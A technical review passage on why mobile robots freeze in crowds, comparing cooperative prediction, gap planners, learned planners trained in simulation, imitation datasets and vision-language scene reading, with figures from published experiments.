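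## Why robots freeze in crowds: the theoretical argument

The robot in the corridor had one pedestrian to avoid and free floor on either side. In a crowd, the same robot may find no safe way forward and freeze, even where a person would have walked through. It either stops or takes a long detour along the wall. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, called this the freezing robot problem and traced it to the way planners predict people's movements.

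According to Trautman's *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), nearly every study before 2010 used a planner that first predicted where everybody would go, then looked for a path around the predictions. Such a planner predicts each person's path separately, as if the robot's presence would not change it.

### Uncertainty grows until the gaps close

A common tool for predicting a walker is the Kalman filter. It keeps an estimate of the person's position and velocity, together with a measure of how far off that estimate may be. To look one step ahead, it assumes that the person keeps their velocity apart from small random accelerations, and updates the uncertainty by

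$$\Sigma_{t+1} = A\,\Sigma_t\,A^{\top} + F\,W\,F^{\top}$$

Here Σ is the uncertainty in position and velocity, *A* carries the estimate one step forward, *W* is the spread of the random accelerations, and *F* converts them into changes of position and velocity. Each new sighting of the person reduces Σ, but a prediction has no future sightings to correct it, so its uncertainty grows with every step.

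Suppose three people walk abreast towards the robot down a passage 6 metres wide, at 1, 3 and 5 metres from the left wall. The robot and the people are again 0.6 metres wide, so the robot's centre has to stay 0.6 metres from each person's centre. The planner knows where the people are now, but knows their sideways speed only to within 0.3 m/s. After *t* seconds, each person blocks a band with a half-width of

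$$b(t) = 0.6 + 0.3\,t \text{ metres}$$

Neighbours are 2 metres apart, so the free strip between two bands is 2 − 2*b*(*t*), or 0.8 − 0.6*t*, metres wide and closes at *t* = 1.33 seconds. The strips along the walls would close at the same moment if the robot's centre could reach the walls. Because of the robot's width, they close after a third of a second.

The robot and the row of pedestrians approach each other at 2 m/s, so they meet after 1.33 seconds if they start 2.7 metres apart. From any further away, the planner finds the whole passage blocked, although there are 1.4 metres of floor between one person and the next. If the robot keeps moving anyway, new measurements narrow the uncertainty bands and the gaps reappear. One second before they meet, each gap is 20 centimetres wider than the robot needs, which leaves the robot little time to line up with it.

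Researchers responded by trying to slow this growth. Some built more detailed models of how individuals walk, according to Trautman's *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013). Du Toit and Burdick instead held the uncertainty at the level of the sensor noise, reasoning that the robot would soon replan with new measurements. Both ideas work for the three people in the passage. With the half-width fixed at 0.6 metres, the strips between them stay open.

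### Why perfect prediction is not enough

With six people in the row, one metre apart, the gaps between neighbouring bodies are 40 centimetres wide, and the robot needs 60. Even a planner that knew everyone's future path exactly would find no way through. A wide enough gap would open if two neighbours each moved 10 centimetres aside. People routinely do this for each other, but a planner that predicts each person separately can't plan on it.

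Trautman turned this into a general argument. The expected cost of a robot path *f*<sup>R</sup> is

$$J(f^{R}) = \int c(f^{R}, f^{1},\dots,f^{n})\;p(f^{1},\dots,f^{n}\mid z_{1:t})\;df^{1}\cdots df^{n}$$

where *f*<sup>1</sup> to *f*<sup>n</sup> are the paths of the *n* people, *z*<sub>1:t</sub> is everything the sensors have measured so far, and *c* adds up the length of the robot's path and the penalties for collisions. If the planner knows the people's paths perfectly, the integral reduces to the cost of driving among those fixed paths. Each extra person on the same floor takes up more of it, so the cheapest remaining path gets more expensive. Uncertainty spreads the possible collisions over still more floor, which makes things worse. Better prediction therefore raises the density at which the robot freezes, but above some density it will freeze anyway.

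The argument doesn't establish what that density is, because it depends on how wide the robot is, how much risk the planner tolerates and how the people are arranged. Six people walking shoulder to shoulder can block a robot in an otherwise empty hall. The argument also largely leaves out waiting. Crowds in stations come in bursts, and a robot that can wait half a minute may get through in a lull, provided that it isn't waiting in a doorway.

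### Predicting the robot and the people together

Trautman considered two ways to account for the robot's movements when predicting where people will walk. One is to predict how people will react to each path the robot might take. He rejected this because it treats the crowd as something the robot can control. If everyone always gives way, the robot's best plan is to drive straight at them. The other, which he and Krause adopted, is to treat the robot as another pedestrian and predict its path jointly with everyone else's.

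Their model is called interacting Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole smooth paths, where an ordinary Gaussian is a distribution over single numbers. Trautman fitted the settings to recorded tracks, so that straight and gently curving walks come out as likely and sharp zigzags as unlikely. A known destination enters as if it were a measurement of where the path ends. The joint prediction is

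$$p(f^{R}, f^{1},\dots,f^{n} \mid z_{1:t}) = \frac{1}{Z}\;\psi(f^{R}, f^{1},\dots,f^{n})\prod_{i\in\{R,1,\dots,n\}} p(f^{i}\mid z^{i}_{1:t})$$

The product on the right multiplies the separate predictions for the robot and each person, given the measurements *z*<sup>i</sup> of that walker. *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The interaction term ψ makes the model cooperative:

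$$\psi = \prod_{i<j}\;\prod_{\tau=t}^{T}\left(1-\alpha\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{|f^{i}(\tau)-f^{j}(\tau)|^{2}}{2h^{2}}\right)\right)$$

The product includes a factor for every pair of walkers, counting the robot as a walker, at every moment τ from now to the end of the prediction at *T*. When two walkers are far apart, their factor is close to 1 and has little effect. As they get closer, it drops towards 1 − α, which makes any future in which they nearly touch improbable. The parameter *h* sets the distance over which this happens, and α, between 0.9 and 0.99 in Trautman's work, sets the strength of the effect.

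For example, suppose a robot drives midway between two people who are one metre apart, with α = 0.99 and *h* = 0.5 metres. At the moment it is level with them, if neither has moved, it is 0.5 metres from each, and the interaction term for those two distances is 0.16. If each person steps 20 centimetres aside, the term rises to 0.39. The separate predictions make that sidestep a little less likely than walking straight on. With a spread of 0.3 metres, they multiply the 0.39 by 0.64, which gives 0.25. This is still higher than 0.16, so the future in which both people make room is more probable than the one in which neither does.

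The robot could also go round the pair, 1.5 metres off its own line. The score for this route depends on how far the robot's own predicted path can spread from that line. With a spread of 1 metre, going round scores 0.28, slightly more than taking the gap. With a spread of half a metre, it scores 0.01, and the robot heads for the gap.

The robot computes the most probable joint future, takes the first step of its own path in that future, then measures again and repeats. That future is hard to find. If each person can move in eight directions at every step, five people over ten steps have 8<sup>50</sup> possible futures, a number with 46 digits. Trautman drew random paths for everyone from the separate predictions and weighted each combination by ψ. Trautman and Patel (2020) found in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory* that even 100,000 such samples often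 missed the cooperative solutions, and they replaced the sampling with an optimisation that took about 0.2 seconds.

Trautman first tested the model on video of crowds outside a university building in Zurich. In ten runs, he gave two planners the start and goal of a real pedestrian who had walked through an oncoming group. The cooperative planner included the interaction term, while the non-cooperative planner used the separate predictions. The pedestrians' paths averaged 378 pixels, the cooperative planner's 370 and the non-cooperative planner's 403. The non-cooperative planner's paths were longer because it usually went around the crowd. Since the people in the video had already stepped aside for the pedestrian, the runs show that the model predicts the gaps people open for one another, but not whether people would do the same for a robot.

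Trautman and Patel repeated this kind of test on 181 stretches of about 10 metres each. A dynamic window planner took a path more than 25 percent longer than the pedestrian's in 48 percent of runs, compared with 1 percent for their cooperative planner. Its evasive paths were not safer, since it came within 21 centimetres of somebody, closer than any two people came in the recording, in 24 percent of runs, compared with 5 percent for the cooperative planner. The two planners differ in more than cooperation, so it is hard to say how much of the gap cooperation explains. Trautman and Patel say that such replays can rule a planner out but can't show that it will work among real people.

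### When nobody makes room

Trautman, Ma and colleagues tried an extended version of the planner in a university cafeteria. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, they concede that the planner's prediction of how people behave is presumably not correct. The obvious worry is that someone won't yield, perhaps because they haven't noticed the robot.

Trautman replies that the measurements eventually outweigh the assumption. As the robot approaches somebody who keeps walking straight, the separate prediction for that person gets narrower, a late sidestep becomes less probable, and the most probable joint future becomes one in which the robot goes round. This is true, but it may happen too late. In the corridor, the correction needed grew quickly as the pedestrian came closer, so a robot that waits for the other person to do their share may lose the time it needed to avoid them by itself.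 If it heads for a 40-centimetre gap that it expects to widen, and the gap doesn't widen, it has to stop in front of two people, who then face the halting problem.

The strength of the assumed cooperation is a guess too. Trautman and Patel object that *h* and α assume a fixed willingness to compromise, which was perhaps tuned to one set of recordings and may not hold elsewhere. Their version estimates this willingness from the spread of each person's predicted path, so a person whose path is hard to predict counts as flexible. The two are not quite the same, since someone wandering along while reading a phone is unpredictable but won't yield.

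People may also make room because they have little choice. In a demonstration in *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (2023), a robot held a clear and steady course towards a narrow gap between two pedestrians, and the gap widened until the robot could pass. The paper describes this as cooperation, but it would look much the same if the two people were getting out of the way of a machine they expected to keep coming. The robot gets through either way, but the difference matters a good deal if the robot is supposed to do a fair share of the adjusting.

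### Planners that rely less on a yield

*Reproducible robot navigation experiment in crowded environment* (2021), from Shizuoka University, describes how Kobayashi and colleagues tested their planner on walkers who had been told not to help the robot. Eight people at a time walked along a strip 2 metres wide and 8 metres long, a density of 0.5 people per square metre, while the robot crossed from one side to the other. The team asked the walkers to go at their natural speed, not to change their behaviour near the robot, and not to learn how it moved over the 18 crossings made with each method. At a walking speed of 1.3 m/s, about 1.3 people a second pass any point along such a strip. A robot driving at 0.7 m/s needs almost 3 seconds to cross, and nearly four people reach its path in that time.

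The planner, called Navigation with Local Human-interaction Prediction, predicts how the people near the robot will interact. Kobayashi and colleagues compared it with planners based on A*, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a grid. They measured the time taken and the number of collisions. To capture disruption that a collision count misses, they also measured how often a walker changed direction to avoid the robot and how many people per second got past. The instruction makes the crowd repeatable and removes the yielding that a cooperation model relies on. It also makes the crowd artificial, since people in a station do change their behaviour near a robot, some to make room and others to look at it.

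Frozone, a planner by Sathyamoorthy and colleagues, is designed to keep the robot out of places where it might freeze. It identifies pedestrians who are closing in on the robot's line and those who are moving more slowly than the robot. It predicts their positions a short time ahead and draws the smallest convex outline around them. If the robot's course would take it into this zone and close to somebody, the robot turns by the smallest angle that avoids the zone or takes it behind the nearest person. Frozone also treats three or more people chatting in a ring as one solid region, so the robot doesn't drive between them.

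In one simulated scenario, a single pedestrian walked straight at the robot and stopped in front of it. When they started 3 metres apart, the robot froze in every run with the dynamic window approach and with each of two learned planners, meaning that it got stuck or swung back and forth for more than 10 seconds. At 4 metres, it froze in 81 to 100 percent of runs with these three methods. With Frozone combined with one of the learned planners, it never froze at either distance.

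However, a trial with one person in open space tests whether the robot turns early enough, while Trautman and Krause's argument concerns crowds where it has nowhere to turn. Frozone's advantage was smaller with groups. In a corridor with 15 pedestrians, it reached its goal without a collision in 60 percent of runs, against 40 percent for the dynamic window approach. With five people moving at random, both succeeded in 60 percent of runs. Above one person per square metre, Frozone returns control to the learned planner. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues say it can't completely avoid freezing unless people cooperate.

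Probst, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Easy Way Through*, assume some cooperation without predicting what form it will take. Their Probabilistic Gap Planner looks 8 seconds ahead and picks a general direction, leaving an ordinary local planner to deal with the next encounter. It predicts people separately, as the old planners did, but it doesn't rule out a path because of a likely collision. It multiplies the collision probability by a discount

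$$\tau_i = \frac{\sigma_{0,R}}{\sigma_{i,R}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{0,k}}{\sigma_{i,k}}$$

where σ<sub>0</sub> is the uncertainty about a position now and σ<sub>i</sub> the uncertainty at step *i*, for the robot *R* and the person *k*. An imminent collision counts in full. With the settings Probst and colleagues used, and both parties moving at 1 m/s, a collision predicted 2 seconds ahead counts for about a third, and one more than 5.5 seconds ahead for a ninth. The growth of uncertainty, which closed the passage in the example with three people, here makes distant conflicts matter less, on the reasoning that both parties still have time to sort them out.

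The planner then scores 22 paths that fan out on either side of the straight line to the goal. It weights progress at each point on a path by the probability of getting that far without a collision, so a path through a dense cluster scores badly but is still allowed.

Probst and colleagues ran 6,600 simulations in a 10 by 10 metre area with up to one person per square metre. Adding the gap planner to a dynamic window planner cut the average crossing from 15.5 to 14.5 seconds. Adding it to a social force planner cut the share of time steps in collision from 1.34 to 0.89 percent, but slowed the robot slightly. With ORCA, that share fell from 0.50 to 0.44 percent, and the change in crossing time was not statistically significant. Paths were typically longer with the gap planner. The team also ran the planner on a Honda robot in a corridor, where it steered the robot behind a crossing pedestrian,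 but they report no measurements from those runs.

In these simulations, the dynamic window planner crossed the stage even without the gap planner, at densities of up to one person per square metre, and strayed very little from the straight line. It makes no allowance for cooperation, but the simulated people followed a social force model, so they moved out of its way regardless. A planner that doesn't predict cooperation can therefore still benefit from it, as long as the robot keeps moving and people can see where it is going. Freezing is worst for a planner that stops at the first sign of risk, because people have less reason to step aside for a robot that is standing still. How well this holds outside a simulation depends on whether real people yield as readily as the simulated ones.

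### A test of prediction quality

Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) measured this with real people in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*. They put two participants at a time in a 3.5-metre square workspace with a robot. The participants built towers from coloured blocks on six small tables, and had to keep crossing the room to fetch the blocks. The robot drove from table to table, supposedly to monitor their progress. The analysis covers 80 participants, half at the University of Michigan with a slim 25-kilogram robot, and half at a laboratory in Toulouse with a 227-kilogram robot twice as wide.

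Each pair did the task five times. The robot always used the same MPPI planner, with a top speed of 0.3 m/s, but a different prediction of the people. In one condition it took no account of them at all. For the other four, the researchers measured the average distance between where the model predicted people would be over the next 4.8 seconds and where they went:

| Prediction model | What it assumes | Error in Michigan | Error in Toulouse |
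|---|---|---|---|
| Static | People stay where they are | 1.44 m | 1.25 m |
| Constant velocity | People keep their present speed and direction | 1.15 m | 0.93 m |
| Human Scene Transformer | People move like the recorded pedestrians it was trained on | 1.20 m | 1.09 m |
| CoHAN | People and robot share the work of avoidance | 1.51 m | 0.95 m |

At both sites, the people and the team as a whole completed slightly fewer goals per second when the robot's predictions were more accurate. Accuracy had no clear effect on how much discomfort or workload participants reported. The robot that ignored people reached the most goals, and its teams also got more done than those with either the Human Scene Transformer or CoHAN. Since this robot ignored people, the participants must have done all the avoiding.

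Part of the explanation is that an average error doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. If a model underestimates how fast someone is walking, the robot may try to pass in front of them without enough time and end up blocking them. An error of the same size in another direction may do no harm.

Stratton and colleagues also estimated how much the robot and the people each did to avoid collisions. Their measure is positive if a person's or robot's movement helps resolve a coming collision, zero if they carry on as before, and negative if they move further into it. In Toulouse, the robot scored 0.18 towards the people, and the people scored 0.02 towards the robot. In Michigan, the robot scored 0.03 and the people −0.04, so on average the people moved slightly into its path. CoHAN, which assumes that both sides share the effort equally, had the largest error of the four models in Michigan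 and nearly the smallest in Toulouse. The researchers suspect that the small robot used in Michigan was easier to ignore. Participants there often reached around it to place a block, and it got stuck near the tables, in the way of people working there. But the sites also differed in culture and in the participants' ages, so the study can't separate these causes.

These results support half of Trautman and Krause's argument. Better predictions of individuals did not, by themselves, make the robot better at getting around people. The results gave less support to the other half, that the robot should count on people to cooperate. However, the setting made cooperation difficult, since the participants had a job to finish and the robot kept coming back. The workspace was also cramped rather than crowded, with two people at a density of 0.16 per square metre. A stranger in a station who is heading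 somewhere else, meets the robot once and has space to step aside may well be more cooperative. CoHAN also needs so much computation that the robot updated its plan only 8 times a second, against 50 for the simplest models, which put it at a further disadvantage.

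## Simulated crowds and learned planners

Most of the planners described so far use a hand-written formula for how people walk or how much they will cooperate. A learned planner replaces the formula with a neural network, which engineers train through practice or examples. Practice can involve thousands of collisions, so it usually takes place in a simulated crowd.

### Learning by trial and error

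In reinforcement learning, the network takes in a description of the situation (the state), picks a movement (the action) and receives a score for the result (the reward). Training adjusts the network to increase its total reward over a whole trip, so designers don't have to specify when the robot should swerve or by how much.

Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot at MIT in this way. The state lists the robot's size, velocity, heading, preferred speed and distance from its goal, together with the position, velocity and size of each person nearby. It leaves out where those people are going, because no sensor measures that. The action is a velocity. The network learns to estimate the value *V* of any state, meaning the reward that the robot can still expect from there. To pick its next move, the planner looks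 for the velocity **u** with the highest

$$R(s,\mathbf{u}) + \gamma^{\,\Delta t\,v_{pref}}\;\mathbb{E}\,[V(s')]$$

where *R* is the immediate reward, *s′* the state one time step Δ*t* later, and E the average over where the other people might have moved by then. The discount γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and *v<sub>pref</sub>* is the robot's preferred speed. Most of the computing happens beforehand. Training a network for groups of four took about nine hours, but the finished network finds an action in 8.7 milliseconds.

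What the planner learns depends on the reward. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation*, give theirs in full. At every step, the robot receives

$$r = -0.025 + \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if it reaches the goal}\\ -20 & \text{if it hits someone } (d \le 0)\\ 10\,(d-0.25) & \text{if } 0<d<0.25\\ 4\,\Delta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

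where *d* is the gap in metres between the robot and the nearest person, and Δ is how many metres closer to the goal it has come. A step that brings it 10 centimetres closer earns 0.4 points. Driving 10 centimetres from somebody costs 1.5 points at every step. Standing still costs only the constant 0.025, so a robot can stand in a doorway for 40 steps and lose a single point.

This reward penalizes collisions, but it accounts for comfort only within 25 centimetres, well inside Hall's intimate distance. It doesn't penalize the robot for disruption, such as making a pedestrian stop abruptly or take a long detour. If a pedestrian jumps aside in time, the robot avoids a penalty. Training on this reward therefore gives a planner no incentive to do its share of the adjusting when other people will do it instead.

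### Writing a norm into the reward

Engineers can add terms to the reward for other kinds of behaviour. Chen and colleagues first trained two simulated robots together with a reward that didn't depend on which side they passed, and the robots still learned to pass each other on the right. But this convention was an accident of training. Two robots of different sizes and speeds passed on the left instead, and a network trained on groups of four tended to pass on the right but also to overtake on the right, which people in a keep-right country don't do.

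The team's solution was to penalise violations of the norm, which are easier to define than good manners. Let the *x* axis point from the robot to its goal and the *y* axis to its left. The penalty for passing on the wrong side is

$$R_{norm} = q \quad\text{if}\quad d_g>3,\;\; 1<x<4,\;\; -2<y<0,\;\; |\phi-\psi|>135^\circ$$

and zero otherwise. Here *q* is a negative number, *d<sub>g</sub>* the distance to the goal in metres, (*x*, *y*) the other person's position, and φ − ψ the angle between the two headings. The robot loses points whenever somebody is coming towards it from 1 to 4 metres ahead and up to 2 metres to its right. To avoid this, it has to get the person onto its left, so it learns to move right early. Similar zones cover overtaking and crossing, and their mirror images produce a robot for countries where people keep left.

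The zone's exact shape hardly matters, because the penalty only has to favour one of two routes that are otherwise about equally good. With zones 30 percent smaller, training took 1,250 simulated episodes instead of 700 but led to much the same behaviour. Much larger zones could prevent training from converging.

In 200 random encounters between two agents, the right-handed planner followed the norm in 98 percent of passes, 85 percent of crossings and 83 percent of overtakings. ORCA, which favors neither side, passed on the right 55 percent of the time. Following the norm increased the average delay only slightly, from 0.27 seconds without the penalty to 0.31 seconds. With four agents, the planner kept to the norm in 88 percent of passes and about 70 percent of crossings and overtakings.

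The robot then drove through MIT's Stata Center at 1.2 m/s, among students and tourists who weren't involved in the project. Over ten runs, about ten people a minute came within 2 metres of it, and the safety driver walking behind never had to intervene. These runs show that a planner trained in simulation could avoid collisions in an ordinary busy corridor. They are weaker evidence about how much the robot disrupted people, because the team didn't report how often people stepped aside and didn't test another planner in the same halls. In *New robot rolls with the rules of pedestrian conduct* (Chu, 2017), Everett said the robot might still need to learn other rules for crowds, such as not splitting up five people walking together.

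### Training among people who don't make room

The MIT planner trained only with agents that followed the same policy, so they did their share to avoid collisions. H2INT, whose reward appears above, instead trains among pedestrians who may ignore it.

Its simulated pedestrians steer by ORCA. Each has its own probability of responding to the robot when the robot is in view. Pedestrians who respond include the robot in their ORCA calculation, while the rest avoid only other pedestrians. At the start of training, pedestrians respond about 80 percent of the time, and this rate is lowered in steps to zero as the robot's success rate improves.

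The planner's input doesn't include who is responding or people's velocities, so it has to infer both from how positions change. The input omits velocities because real sensors measure them poorly. The planner's network is a transformer that weighs, in two stages, how relevant each person is to each of the others and to the robot. The second stage refines the first, and a memory carries information from one moment to the next.

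Shen, Chen and colleagues compared H2INT with six other planners, using 500 simulated runs for each planner in each setting. A run succeeds if the robot reaches its goal in time without touching anyone. The table gives the success rates for five of the seven, in percent:

| Planner | 20 people, 70% respond | 20 people, 30% respond | 20 people, none respond | 30 people, none respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
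| H2INT | 99 | 94 | 95 | 88 |
| AIG-GST (learned) | 92 | 82 | 89 | 70 |
| SARL (learned) | 88 | 73 | 53 | 45 |
| ORCA | 97 | 78 | 69 | 43 |
| Social force | 65 | 31 | 27 | 12 |

ORCA ranks second when most of the simulated people respond to the robot, and close to last with 30 people who don't. This is as expected, because ORCA leaves half of each correction to the other party. It does well among simulated people who also run ORCA, until they stop taking the robot into account. AIG-GST does better when nobody responds than when 30 percent do, perhaps because people who never react are easier to predict than people who sometimes do.

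H2INT was also trained among simulated people who did not react to it, which may explain part of its lead. Its network design also seems to contribute, since versions with one component removed or simplified did worse in the same test. A robot that hits someone on 12 percent of its trips could not work in a station, but the test is harsher than reality in one respect, because people in a station generally look where they are going.

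It may be gentler in another respect, crowd density. The paper gives the number of pedestrians but not the floor area, so the density is unknown. In the standard layout, people start around a circle and walk to the opposite side. If the circle was about 18 metres across, roughly the length of ORCA's average path with 20 people, the density with 30 people would be only about 0.12 per square metre, though they all converge on the middle. H2INT succeeded in 91 to 99 percent of runs with 30 people in three layouts it had not been trained on, depending on how many of the people responded.

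The team also tested H2INT on a real robot in an exhibition hall, using a laser scanner to detect people. They describe one run, in which the robot reached its goal without a collision. They present the run as a check that the planner works with real sensor data, and say that broader field studies are still needed. Many learned planners fail when moved from simulation to real robots. Trepella and colleagues left learned planners out of their laboratory comparison because most of those trained with a social cost performed poorly in real conditions, and a popular one made only one decision every two seconds on their robot's computer.

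### What simulated people can and cannot show

The H2INT comparison took 31,500 runs, which would be very hard to do with real people. With 500 runs per setting, chance shifts a success rate by about 3 percentage points either way, so the gap between 88 and 70 percent in the simulation is too large to be due to chance. Each planner is also tested against the same kinds of crowd. Engineers can repeat rare events, such as a child chasing a ball into the robot's path, as often as they like without endangering anyone.

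A simulator can also vary one cause at a time. Kobayashi and colleagues had to ask their walkers not to help the robot and hope that they complied, whereas in a simulation researchers can set the proportion of pedestrians who help. Varying that proportion here showed how much planners such as SARL and ORCA depend on people making room.

Francis and colleagues require a fair benchmark to have well-defined scenarios, performance measures, and a system for running planners among pedestrians. Several simulators meet these requirements, but pedestrians behave quite differently in each.

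*SocNavBench* (Biswas, Wang and colleagues, 2021) builds its scenarios from recordings of real pedestrians, so its simulated people weave, dawdle and bunch up as real people did. However, Trepella and colleagues point out that the simulator doesn't fully support reactions to the robot. If the robot stops in a doorway, a replayed pedestrian won't wait, squeeze past or turn back, but will keep to the recorded path. The simulator may then count a collision where a real crowd would have formed a queue. Replay can also make the robot's task too easy, because the robot can use a gap that people in the recording opened for somebody else. A planner trained on such recordings could learn to look for these gaps, which real pedestrians may not open for a cleaning machine.

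Simulated people in *HuNavSim* (2023) react to the robot. The simulator adds a range of individual behaviours to a general model of walking, so a planner can't simply adapt to one kind of pedestrian. SEAN 2.0, another simulator, sets up typical social situations in which people also respond to the robot according to behaviour models. Both are better than recordings for studying blocking, because a robot in the way can make someone slow down or go round it. But how readily the person does so, and whether they mind, depends on what the programmers assumed.

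A planner could exploit this model. If simulated people always get out of the way, and the reward doesn't penalize the robot for making them move, the best-scoring plan may be to drive straight at them. Trautman had rejected one kind of prediction for the same reason. SARL's drop from 88 to 53 percent doesn't prove that it had learned to do this, since a crowd that ignores the robot is also harder to cross. But a developer who tested SARL only among pedestrians who made way for it would have badly overestimated its performance.

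*SocialNav* (2025) reconstructs nine real places, including parks, streets and offices, in photographic detail and adds digital people at random. The detail helps in testing robots that steer by camera, but it doesn't make the digital people respond more realistically when a robot blocks their path. ORCA models each pedestrian as a disc with a destination, and leaves out suitcases, children held by the hand and places in a queue unless someone programs them in.

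Real people can also take part in simulations through virtual reality. The SEAN Together dataset contains eight-second scenes of robots navigating in virtual reality, with people's ratings of how competent and surprising the robot seemed and how clear its intentions appeared. These ratings are relevant to comfort, but they don't capture physical inconveniences such as having to move a suitcase out of a robot's way.

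### Learning from human drivers

Imitation learning trains a network on recordings of a person steering a robot among real pedestrians rather than simulated ones. The network learns to give the same commands as the person in the same situation, so designers don't have to set a penalty for cutting through a queue.

The best-known collection of such recordings is the *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* by Karnan, Nair and colleagues (2022). Four people drove a wheeled robot and a legged robot around the University of Texas campus in Austin, recording 8.7 hours of driving over 40 kilometres, mostly at busy times and partly near the football stadium on game days.

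The team trained a network on part of this driving and compared it with move_base, the standard navigation software in the older Robot Operating System. On recordings kept out of the training, the greatest gap between the planned path and the human driver's path averaged 0.26 (presumably metres) for the network and 1.25 for move_base. Then 14 people each met the legged robot, once while standing in its way and once while walking towards it. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the network 4.4 for consideration and 4.7 for safety, and move_base 2.9 for both. The difference is large, but move_base isn't designed to be considerate, so a planner with a penalty for disturbing people would have been a stronger baseline. The robot also met only one person at a time.

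Human drivers behave differently enough that a separate network could tell two of the drivers apart with 74 percent accuracy from ten seconds of driving. These differences are a problem for imitation. If one driver passes a group on the left and another passes it on the right, a network trained to minimise its average error may steer between the two paths, straight at the group, as MPPI can when it averages opposite swerves.

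SCAND also has few examples of situations in which robots tend to block people. It contains 74 labelled stretches of moving with the flow of people, but only 15 narrow doorways and 6 crossings of a standing queue. The driver walked about 2 metres behind the robot, so some pedestrians may have been reacting to the driver.

*ACME* (Marpally, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims to fill these gaps with 29 hours of driving by seven robots at eight sites in Germany, Japan, Singapore, Spain and the United States. Drivers picked a destination in advance and sought out crowds, corners and narrow corridors. The data include 328 labelled encounters with queues and 306 passages through doorways or lifts. Drivers of remote-controlled robots also kept as far away as was safe, so that people would think the robot was driving itself. This was impossible with the suitcase-shaped robots, which a person walks beside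 and holds by the handle. These robots account for more than a third of the hours, and Marpally and colleagues note that pedestrians respond mainly to the person holding the handle.

To measure how difficult these scenes are, the team had a conventional planner try, once per second, to reach a point 5 metres further along the human-driven robot's path. It failed about twice as often per minute as on SCAND, mostly because somebody was standing at that point. The team also tested ViNT and NoMaD, two general-purpose learned models that steer by camera. ViNT's predicted end point was off by an average of 0.85 metres in ACME and 0.46 metres in SCAND, and NoMaD's by 1.44 and 0.79 metres. Both models had trained on SCAND, so their larger errors in ACME could be due to harder scenes, unfamiliar ones, or both.

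Distance from a human driver's recorded path is also a limited measure of how polite a planner's route is. A route that passes a family on the other side is far from the recorded path but may be just as polite, while a route that stays within half a metre of it may cut between parent and child. The people in the recording also can't react to the planner's route.

According to *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning, real recordings are too few and too uniform to train a complete planner, and simulated ones are not realistic enough. The survey recommends combining the two, using simulation for most of the training and recordings of human driving to teach social behavior.

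### Reading a scene with a vision-language model

A costmap doesn't record that a row of people is a queue. A vision-language model, which takes in images and answers in text, might recognise the queue because it has learned from huge numbers of pictures and descriptions of everyday life. *VLM-Social-Nav* (2024) used such a model, without training it for the task, to help score a robot's possible actions in four indoor situations. Speed was one obstacle, since these models can take too long to answer for a robot that must replan many times a second.

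Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SocialNav-SUB*, tested whether the models understand such scenes in the first place. They took 60 crowded scenes from SCAND, each 2.5 seconds long, and numbered the people in the pictures. The models also got a plan view of everyone's position. The 4,968 multiple-choice questions covered where people were, how they moved, and how they and the robot were dealing with each other. At least five people answered the questions for each scene. A model's score is the average proportion of these people who gave the same answer:

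| Source of the answers | All questions | Positions | Movement | Social questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most common human answer | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| o4-mini | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| One person, on average | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

People disagreed so often that even their most common answer scored only 0.74. The best model, o4-mini, did about as well as a typical person but slightly worse than a set of hand-written rules. The rules had an advantage because they used people's measured positions, while the models had to estimate them from the pictures. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since, so today's best may well beat the rules. Speed could still be a problem, because Munje and colleagues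 considered the reasoning models too demanding to run in real time on a robot.

*STARS* (Tsoi, Munje and colleagues, 2026) used a small specialised network instead. It represented the same scenes as a web of people and robots, linked by how their relative positions changed, and sorted pedestrians into those avoiding someone, those following someone and those taking no notice. The network scored 0.50 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. This was clearly better than the 0.29 scored by an ordinary network without the web, but it still made many mistakes. A robot must be able to recognise when people are avoiding it if it is to learn not to block them.

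In *Social-LLaVA*, Payandeh, Song and colleagues (2025) retrained a fairly small vision-language model on 40,000 questions and answers that people had written about 2,000 SCAND scenes. Fifteen judges rated its answers to 50 questions on a scale of 1 to 5. Social-LLaVA's proposed actions averaged 4.19, against 3.46 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.77 for GPT-4V, which had been given only three worked examples. In one scene, a person approached through a passage narrowed by a pillar. The two general models proposed driving on, which would have blocked the person, while Social-LLaVA proposed stopping to give way.

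The judges rated sentences, though, and Social-LLaVA's proposals don't include a position or a speed. Stopping in a narrow passage helps only if the robot stops where the other person can get by, and stopping can also cause the halting problem. When the team tried the model on a real robot, the robot steered around people in conversation instead of interrupting them, but a fixed rule had to translate the model's text into one of three commands: go straight, turn left or turn right.

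## Laboratory tests with real people

In a laboratory, researchers can replace simulated pedestrians with real people and still repeat the same encounter with different planners. Gao and Huang (2022) reviewed 177 papers in *Evaluation of Socially-Aware Robot Navigation* and distinguished two kinds of test. In a case study, researchers tell people how to walk, for example straight at the robot, while in a laboratory study they give people a task and let them choose how to do it. RESONATE, the largest recent comparison of planners, is mostly a case study.

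### What the tests measure

Most tests record whether the robot reached its goal, how long it took, how far it drove and how much it turned. They usually add the closest distance to a person, the share of time the robot spent within personal distance, and people's ratings. Some of these numbers are hard to interpret on their own. Path irregularity, for instance, is the amount of unnecessary turning per metre:

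$$PI = \frac{\text{robot's rotation} - \text{smallest rotation needed}}{\text{path length}}$$

Gao and Huang ask whether a value of 0.72 would be good, and answer that it depends on the surroundings and perhaps the culture.

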